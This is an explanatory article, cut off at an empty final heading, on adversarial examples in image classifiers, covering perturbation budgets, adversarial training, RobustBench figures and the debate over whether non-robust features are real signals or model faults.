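# Human perception, adversarial examples and the features a classifier should use

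## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog, frog or truck. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which do as well as people or better on standard tests of object recognition. However, someone with access to a network can usually change its answer from dog to truck by altering a picture so slightly that nobody notices. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. People mostly don't make this kind of error. Since 2013, much of the research on adversarial examples has tried to prevent these errors, and other research has tried to explain them. One explanation is that the networks use patterns that really are in the photographs but that people do not use. This raises the question of what makes a piece of evidence the right one to use.

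### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. For convenience, each number can run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full strength). Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 on this scale.

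A list of 3,072 numbers also gives the position of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space, just as two numbers give the position of a point on a map. Every possible image of that size is one point in this space, and the great majority look like television static. A classifier is a function on this space. Given a point, the network computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability. The network's parameters, often many millions of adjustable numbers, determine how the scores depend on the pixels. In training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs, computes a loss (a number that grows as the correct class gets less probability) and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

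A classifier's answers divide the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet. Two classes tie for the highest score there, so a tiny step to either side determines which one the classifier picks. Training shapes this surface only indirectly, because it rewards correct answers on the training photographs without specifying how far the boundary should be from each one.

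### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that the decision boundary is often extremely close to ordinary images. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a network classified a picture of a yellow school bus as an ostrich after changes too faint for a person to see were made across the image.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal definition. Take an image x whose correct class is c\*, and add a perturbation δ, which is a list of changes to the pixel values. The perturbation is adversarial if it meets two conditions:

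argmax p(c | x + δ) ≠ c\*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand condition requires the most probable class for the altered image to differ from the correct one, and the right-hand condition requires the alteration to be small. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the overall size of a list of changes as a single number, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget.

A network can be stable under one norm and fragile under another, because the norms allow different changes to an image. The most common choice, written ℓ∞, measures the largest change to any single pixel value. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attacker may move each of an image's 3,072 values up or down by eight brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and a common CIFAR-10 budget for it is 0.5. Shifting every value by 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows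 an attacker to change one pixel value by half its full range, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

Some attacks exceed this kind of budget. In 2017 a team from the University of Michigan put brightly coloured stickers on a stop sign and showed that a network could classify it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People can see the stickers but disregard them. Researchers concentrate on perturbations with small norms because norms are easy to compute and compare, although they are a poor measure of what looks similar to people.

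### How small changes add up

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known adversarial example, a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after they added a faint layer of what looks like noise. They also proposed an explanation that a very simple classifier can illustrate.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, dog and truck, and computes a single score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results:

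s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

Suppose a linear classifier computes a score s as a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, and outputs "dog" if s is positive and "truck" if s is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts 8/255 from each pixel value with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to each one with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96.

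If the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, the changes are just as large and a person would see much the same faint speckle, but most of their effects on the score cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n, here about 55, so the score typically moves by 55 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. For a dog picture with a score of 0.5, the effect of random noise would have to be almost 29 times its typical size to change the answer. The aligned perturbation is more than large enough to change it. The ratio between the two effects is √n, so it grows with the number of pixels and reaches about 388 for ImageNet's 150,528 values.

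Real networks are not linear, but most behave roughly linearly over a short enough distance, with the slope of the loss at each pixel value acting as the weight. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack computes these slopes and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the slopes at each one, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

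The linear argument explains the size of the effect well. It doesn't explain as well why training should produce weights that line up with patterns people cannot see, and there are several rival explanations. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric one. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. By one measure, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about ten. If the region for "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog lies close to it. Some of that spread surely comes from the starting points, since random noise varies in every dimension. Even so, the search turned many different noise images into ones the network confidently classified as cats, though no person would see a cat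 in any of them.

### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation lowers both.

It is hard to establish that an image has no adversarial version within the budget, because the budget allows far too many perturbations to try them all. In practice, evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. A better attack may succeed on some of those images, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. For example, one network studied in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 46.5% on ImageNet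 images under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard in the field, reports AutoAttack results next to the lowest figure from any evaluation. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to the method lowered this to 73.10%, and it ranks second. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

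A lower bound on the true value can come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for a given image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which such a proof succeeds, and this share can never exceed the AutoAttack figure. For one small network on RobustBench the two are close, at 32.24% certified and 32.64% under AutoAttack. However, that network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and exact proofs do not scale to large networks, so the networks with the highest scores have only an upper bound.

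### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train on the attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

minimise over θ:  Σᵢ  max { L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network f, the xᵢ are the training images with labels yᵢ, and L is the loss. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. For each batch of images, the program first runs a few steps of an attack, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the result. Since a few steps only approximate the maximum, the procedure does not guarantee that the finished network is robust. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as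 much computation as ordinary training.

For the linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation always lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (the 0.96 above). Suppose a pixel value averages 0.51 in dog pictures and 0.49 in truck pictures. A weight of size w on that pixel adds 0.01w to the average score for the correct class, but the attacker can subtract 0.031w. Because the attacker can subtract more than the weight adds, adversarial training drives the weight towards zero, even though the pixel carries some information about the class. Researchers call this kind of evidence a non-robust feature.

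Real networks also lose clean accuracy when they are made robust. The table compares clean accuracy with robust accuracy under ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The figures for the ImageNet leader on RobustBench come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares all 186 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
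|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | Leaderboard's best (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | Leaderboard's best (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | One billion parameters, web-scale data (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

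An ordinary network classifies almost 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but the zero in the top row means that every test image has an adversarial version within eight brightness steps. Adversarial training has fixed much of this problem, largely through scale. The best CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and Wang and colleagues used more than a billion pictures from the web. Progress on the leaderboard then seems to have stalled, since Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024 in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 network still classifies about one test image in five correctly in its original form but incorrectly after an adversarial change.

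The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, well above any robust network in the table. This comparison slightly favours the ordinary networks, which often have better designs. But when Bunzel matched each of the 30 robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard with an ordinary network of the same design, the robust ones were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Andrew Ilyas, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that accuracy falls because adversarial training forces a network to ignore information that would help it classify. Ilyas added that one could argue "the loss in accuracy is not necessarily a bad thing" if the aim is for networks to recognise images as people do.

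### Whose mistake it is

The formal definition of an adversarial example assumes that the altered photograph has the same correct class as the original, without requiring anyone to look at it. This assumption is justified because people who did look would give the same answer for both. Reznik and colleagues make this explicit by describing adversarial examples as changes that leave the image "perceptually unchanged to human observers".

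The correct label for an altered photograph seems to depend on what people see in it, not only on what was in front of the camera. Suppose someone repaints a photograph of a dog, pixel by pixel, until everybody sees a truck. Few people would then fault a classifier for answering "truck", even though the camera photographed a dog. This case differs from an adversarial example because people's answer changed.

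*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls adversarial vulnerability "a human-centric phenomenon". If the faint pattern that turns "dog" into "truck" occurs more often in pictures of trucks, a network that answers "truck" has followed evidence that people happen not to use. Its answer is wrong by definition, because people's answer stayed the same. The definition takes human perception as the standard but leaves open whether that standard is right for a classifier.

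## Useful features and robust features

An argument that a network follows real evidence needs a definition of evidence that doesn't depend on what people see. Ilyas and colleagues supply one by defining a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. They judge a feature by how well the number predicts the label and how much an attacker can change the number. They used this definition to design altered training sets, which test whether adversarial perturbations carry information about the classes or only exploit flaws in one network.

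### Definitions

In a two-class problem with dogs and trucks, the label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a truck. The training and test images and their labels come from the same data distribution D. A feature f might measure how furry an image is, how blue its upper half is, or something that no language has a word for. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over D, which makes features comparable.

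A feature is ρ-useful (rho-useful), for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over images and labels from D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature is high for a dog or low for a truck, so the average measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label. If the correlation is negative, reversing the feature's sign makes it useful.

A feature is γ-robustly useful (gamma-robustly useful), for some γ above zero, if

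E[ min { y · f(x + δ) : δ ∈ Δ(x) } ] ≥ γ

The set Δ(x) contains the perturbations that the attacker may apply to image x, usually all those within the budget ε. For each image, the attacker picks the perturbation that damages this feature most. The feature must still correlate with the correct label on average.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful even for γ = 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

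The pixel value from the previous section averages 0.51 in dog pictures and 0.49 in truck pictures. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.25. The scaled feature is then (x − 0.5)/0.25, and its usefulness is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the pixel by 0.031 in the wrong direction, which lowers the 0.04 to about −0.09, so the feature is useful but non-robust. With a budget of 2/255, the result would stay just above zero and the same feature would count as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget, just as its usefulness depends on the data distribution.

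### Why ordinary training does not prefer ears

In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights and outputs the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

Deep networks fit this description if one treats the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the features, since the last layer only computes weighted sums of them. The simplest loss that rewards correct answers is the negative of the average of y times the total. If both classes are equally common, b drops out and the loss becomes

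loss = −Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

Usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects this formula. If pointed ears and a faint background pattern have the same correlation with the label, swapping one for the other does not change the loss. The formula does not depend on whether a feature is visible or belongs to the animal. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

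In real training, a network's design and training algorithm make some features easier to learn than others, so two equally useful features may get different weights. But there is no reason to expect the features a network learns most easily to be the ones humans prefer. Adversarial training changes the incentive by replacing each term with its value under attack, which lowers the weight of a fragile pixel.

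### A training set that makes networks robust

If vulnerability comes from non-robust features, then removing those features from the training images should produce a robust network without any adversarial training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They built what they call a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

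1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and record the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same outputs as the dog.
4. Add the adjusted image to the new training set with the label "dog".

The starting image is chosen at random, so its class has nothing to do with the new label. Any feature that the robust network doesn't use should keep roughly the value it had in the starting image, and should therefore become useless for predicting the label. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't change those features much, which the researchers had no direct way to check.

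They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
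| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images withstood almost half of the attacks at the smaller budget. The control network was slightly more accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness, so the matching procedure alone does not produce robustness. Networks of a different design showed the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encode the first network's parameters.

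The result rules out any explanation that attributes vulnerability entirely to how networks are built or trained. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments in the online journal Distill, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that the same architecture and training algorithm produced a fragile network on one dataset and a fairly robust one on another. They do not blame the dataset alone, since a given architecture might be unable to learn some of the fragile features in the data.

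Training on the robustified set still gives much less robustness than adversarial training. Part of the gap arises because the new images differ from real photographs. At the smaller budget, the network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on unseen robustified images but only 48.27% on ordinary test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a larger gap when they repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. Their network kept 42.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. They then used this network as the filter for another round and got images much like those of the control set. They conclude that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up again. The procedure therefore seems to weaken non-robust features rather than remove them.

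### Training sets that look mislabelled

The robustified set shows that changing the features in the data changes how robust a network becomes, but not that an adversarial perturbation itself contains anything useful. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the perturbations are the main or only correct guide to the classes.

Ilyas et al. (2019) took a training image, say of a dog, and chose a target class. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make an ordinary network output that class, then stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.5, small enough that a person looking at the new training set would see ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In the random-label set, they chose each image's target at random. In the shifted-label set, the target was the next class on the list, so every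 dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse".

Finally, they trained new networks from scratch on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
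|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks recognised dogs even though the only dogs labelled "dog" in their training data were those whose random target happened to match. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because guessing would score only 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

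As Engstrom and colleagues argue, these results imply that the perturbations alter features that help to classify ordinary images. Suppose the perturbations instead exploited only a quirk of the first network, such as a pattern that it had weighted heavily through overfitting but that is unrelated to the class of new photographs. An attacker could use the pattern to change the network's classifications, and a second network could learn from the altered images to associate the pattern with the label. But this association would not help the second network classify clean test photographs, so it would do no better than chance on them.

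### Why the lower figure is the stronger evidence

The random-label set can still teach a network to use a robust feature. Suppose such a feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. Random labels make the feature uncorrelated with the label, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the target class, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn from this small correlation that high values go with "cat", and then classify clean images by a feature that people can see.

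Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a classifier on the random-label images using only ten linear features that are provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so visible features can account for a good part of the 63.3%, and perhaps more if nonlinear features were included.

The shifted-label set avoids this problem. In the two-class version, every cat has the label "dog", or −1. The attack can lower the robust feature from 1 to 0.9, but its product with the new label is still −0.9. A network that learned the feature would associate it with the wrong class and misclassify clean images. Goh's robust features gave only 6.81% accuracy here, below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the networks' accuracy on this set.

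Ilyas and colleagues also used the shifted labels to test which kind of evidence a network relies on when both kinds fit the training data. A network that learned the visible features should label a clean photograph of a dog "frog", and one that learned the perturbations should label it "dog". The trained network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. The researchers then built the set with an adversarially trained network, whose classifications small perturbations rarely change. A network trained on this set gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%, so it had learned the shifted labels from the visible features. This contrast is perhaps the clearest evidence in the paper, because the two training sets look much the same to a person but lead to opposite behaviour.

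Other researchers have reproduced the basic finding several times. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, were sceptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the experiments and got the same results. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

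The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets. The networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment used only random labels, so these results don't rule out Goh's loophole.

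There is also some mathematical support. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki analysed how networks with one hidden layer can learn the correct classes from mislabelled adversarial examples, assuming that the training images are mutually orthogonal. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), their later paper, develops the theory for wide networks. Both papers analyse networks far simpler than those in the experiments.

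### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different design and different training images. This would make sense if the attacks exploit useful patterns in the data. Networks that learn from the same kind of photographs tend to find the same patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern misleads every network that relies on it. It would be hard to explain if each network had its own accidental flaws.

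Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measuring each design's accuracy on clean photographs. When given ordinary training instead, the designs that learned more from the ResNet-50's perturbations were also fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's work supports the same conclusion, since new networks learned almost nothing from perturbations that Nakkiran built specifically not to transfer.

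### A model with two Gaussian clouds

To study the mechanism exactly, Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a point x comes from a Gaussian with mean y·μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. Once a program has learned μ and Σ, the most accurate rule is

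C(x) = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

If the features vary independently, the weight on each is simply its mean divided by its variance.

If one such feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, their weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250. The second feature has smaller values but is better evidence, because its class means are ten standard deviations apart, while those of the first are only four apart. The first feature alone classifies 97.7% of points correctly, and the two together misclassify fewer than one in ten million.

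Suppose an attacker can move each point by a straight-line distance of 0.15. Before the attack, the score 4x₁ + 250x₂ for a point of class +1 averages 29, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. The most damaging shift runs almost entirely along the second feature and lowers the score by about 37.5. This brings the average down to −8.5 and accuracy down to about 6%. A classifier that used only the first feature would still get 95.5% right, because a shift of 0.15 is less than a third of that feature's standard deviation.

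The attack succeeds because the attacker and the classifier measure distance differently. The classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts each direction in units of the data's own spread:

d(x, μ)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

By this measure, a shift of 0.15 is 7.5 units along the second feature but only 0.3 along the first. Both shifts use the same amount of the attacker's budget. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attack does the least harm when the data vary equally in every direction, which makes the two measures proportional.

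In this theorem, "harm" is the rise in a loss that measures how badly the Gaussian model fits the shifted points. It does not count misclassifications. Its formula does not contain μ, so a narrow direction adds to the harm even if it carries no information about the class. The theorem therefore describes fragile directions in general, and showing what happens when a fragile direction is also useful requires a calculation like the one above.

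A second theorem describes robust training. It leaves the means unchanged but replaces each standard deviation σ with a larger one:

σ_robust = σ/2 + √( σ²/4 + 1/λ )

The number λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. Setting it in the example so that the attacker's typical shift is 0.15 raises the first standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.54, but raises the second from 0.02 to 0.16. Training treats the fragile feature as eight times noisier than it is, and its weight falls from 250 to 3.7. The resulting classifier gets 98.7% of points right without an attack and 96.2% with one. Both accuracies are higher than with the first feature alone, so in this case reducing the weight of a fragile feature works better than discarding it.

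The model also suggests why the gradients of robust networks (the directions in which pixel changes most affect the score) tend to look more meaningful to people. In the example, the angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class means is 83 degrees for the ordinary classifier and 42 degrees for the robust one. According to a third theorem, robust training reduces this angle in the worst case over possible means.

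Real data contain far more than two features. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to linear classifiers with many features of several types in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024). They found that adversarial training can defend some directions without reducing accuracy, so robustness and accuracy do not conflict in every direction.

### Ensembles and containments

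The definitions cover any function of the pixels, which makes them general but may also let in functions that nobody would call a feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, tested this with linear features, which compute a weighted sum aᵀx and divide it by its standard deviation ‖a‖_Σ. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖_Σ

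The first term is ordinary usefulness. In the second, ‖a‖∗ is the most an attacker can change the sum per unit of budget, so the whole term is how many standard deviations the attacker can move the feature.

Goh then looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main directions along which the pictures vary. The directions that capture fine detail were less robust but also less useful. No single direction was both highly useful and non-robust, so Goh combined directions to construct such features.

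An "ensemble" adds up many fragile features that are individually almost useless. For example, if all 3,072 pixel values had a usefulness of 0.04, like the pixel discussed earlier, and varied independently (in real photographs they don't), their sum would classify almost 99% of images correctly. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could shift all of them at once and reduce the accuracy to practically zero. Goh thought ensembles were closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

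A "containment" mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the useful feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and an attacker can move the useless feature, which has no correlation with the label, by five standard deviations. If the two are independent, an equal mixture scaled to a variance of 1 has a usefulness of about 0.64, which falls to −2.9 or lower under attack. The mixture is therefore a useful non-robust feature by definition, even though all its information about the class comes from the robust part.

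If all the networks' non-robust features were containments, the networks would be using the same visible evidence as people while also being sensitive to irrelevant patterns, and there would be no hidden signal to explain.

The shifted-label experiment counts against this possibility, as both Goh and Engstrom and colleagues observe. An attack on a containment changes only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a new network trained on the resulting images would learn to connect that part with the wrong label. Such a network should do worse than chance on clean photographs, but the actual networks reached 43.7% accuracy. The experiment distinguishes two cases that the definition treats as the same. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too broad in this respect, and Goh described finding a short definition that separates ensembles from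 containments as an open problem.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes another explanation, which is harder to exclude. Many non-robust features may respond to small, highly predictive parts of things that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Networks would then differ from people in being far more sensitive to familiar features. A perturbation might add a trace of nose that is too faint for people to see but strong enough for a network to detect. Learning from such traces would also help a new network recognise real dogs, so the shifted-label result fits this explanation just as well.

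### In what sense the phenomenon is human

The two-Gaussian model illustrates what Ilyas and colleagues mean when they call adversarial vulnerability human-centric. Its second feature is excellent evidence of the class, and it is fragile only by the attacker's measure of distance. Relative to the data's own spread, a shift of 0.15 along that feature is enormous, so it is unsurprising that the classifier's answer changes. With photographs, the measure depends on human perception because the attacker's budget is meant to allow only changes that people overlook.

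The experiments show that standard attacks alter patterns that predict the class of unaltered photographs, and that networks can learn to classify from such patterns, but not that all adversarial examples work this way. Engstrom and colleagues say that some can come from faults such as overfitting, and Nakkiran constructed examples that seem to come from such faults.

The experiments also did not measure human perception. The formal definitions do not refer to people, since Δ(x) can be any set of perturbations, and the researchers relied on the small budget and on sample images to show that people would see no difference. "Non-robust" and "invisible to people" are separate properties. A change that exceeds the budget may still go unnoticed, and a feature can withstand every allowed perturbation even if people do not use it. The average colour of the background, for example, is very hard to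 change within a small budget, but few people would use it to tell a frog from a truck.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation of a network's answer cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person. They recommend building "human priors" (assumptions about which features people would accept) into training. Their results give good reason to think that ordinary training will not supply such priors by itself. Whether a classifier should have them depends on what it is for, because the features they would exclude are useful by the framework's definition.

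## Signals in the data or faults in the model

The shifted-label experiment shows that standard attacks alter patterns that predict the classes of ordinary photographs. It does not rule out another kind of adversarial example, in which the attack exploits a fault in one trained network without altering any pattern that would help to classify a photograph. If all adversarial examples were of that kind, better training would eventually remove them, and we would not need to ask which patterns a classifier should use.

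### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a truck. On the signal hypothesis, the perturbation adds a pattern that occurs more often in photographs of trucks than in other photographs. Because the pattern is in the data, any classifier trained on such photographs could learn it. On the fault hypothesis, the perturbation raises the network's truck score without adding anything that correlates with trucks in unaltered photographs. The error comes from an irregularity in the network's decision boundary, which might result from too few training images, wrong labels or randomly chosen initial parameters.

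The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature can't distinguish signals in the data from faults in the model. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. A feature can be any function of the pixels, so an accurate network's score is itself a feature. The score is useful because it correlates with the label on clean images, and if an attack can reverse it, it counts as non-robust whatever the cause of the weakness.

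Researchers therefore rely on two behavioural tests, transfer and learning. A signal should also mislead other networks and teach a new network to recognise real trucks, whereas a fault should do neither. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares transfer to software, where different programs written in haste are unlikely to contain the same bug.

### Attacks that do not transfer

Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that fail both tests. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane probably makes the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and this blue is a real signal. To avoid adding such signals, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points and changed what the attack minimises:

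L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, source class)

The first term is the usual one, which pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ at the right answer. The attack can then succeed only through changes that affect f but not the others.

Nakkiran tested the new perturbations on a freshly trained network outside the group of ten, then used them to repeat the shifted-label experiment. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2. The last two columns describe a network trained on the perturbed images and tested on clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

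| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Gives the correct label after training | Gives the shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. Networks trained on its images learned the shifted labels from the visible contents, as a person would. Part of this result may come from the attack's second term, which rewards changes that strengthen the evidence for the source class. In the shifted-label set, that evidence predicts the wrong label. To avoid this complication, Crawford and colleagues also built a random-label set, in which the source class doesn't predict the label. A network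 trained on that set reached 11.3% accuracy on clean photographs, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% when the training images came from ordinary attacks.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data contain no fragile signal. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. To fit a wrongly labelled white square among correctly labelled ones, the network has to change its answer over a very short distance, and this seems to bring the boundary between the two answers close to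 the other images as well. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the images.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such faults exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing the faults will not eliminate adversarial examples, because some of them come from useful features. They also count Nakkiran's result as support. Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models, and a model trained on images containing them learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary images. This fits their earlier finding that the better perturbations transfer, the more a model can learn from them.

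That reply seems right about the main point. Engstrom and colleagues also stress that networks trained on shifted labels rely more on the perturbations than on the visible contents, but when Nakkiran used ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, the network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. Which of the two a network relies on more therefore depends on the attack and its budget.

### Other reasons why the networks might learn

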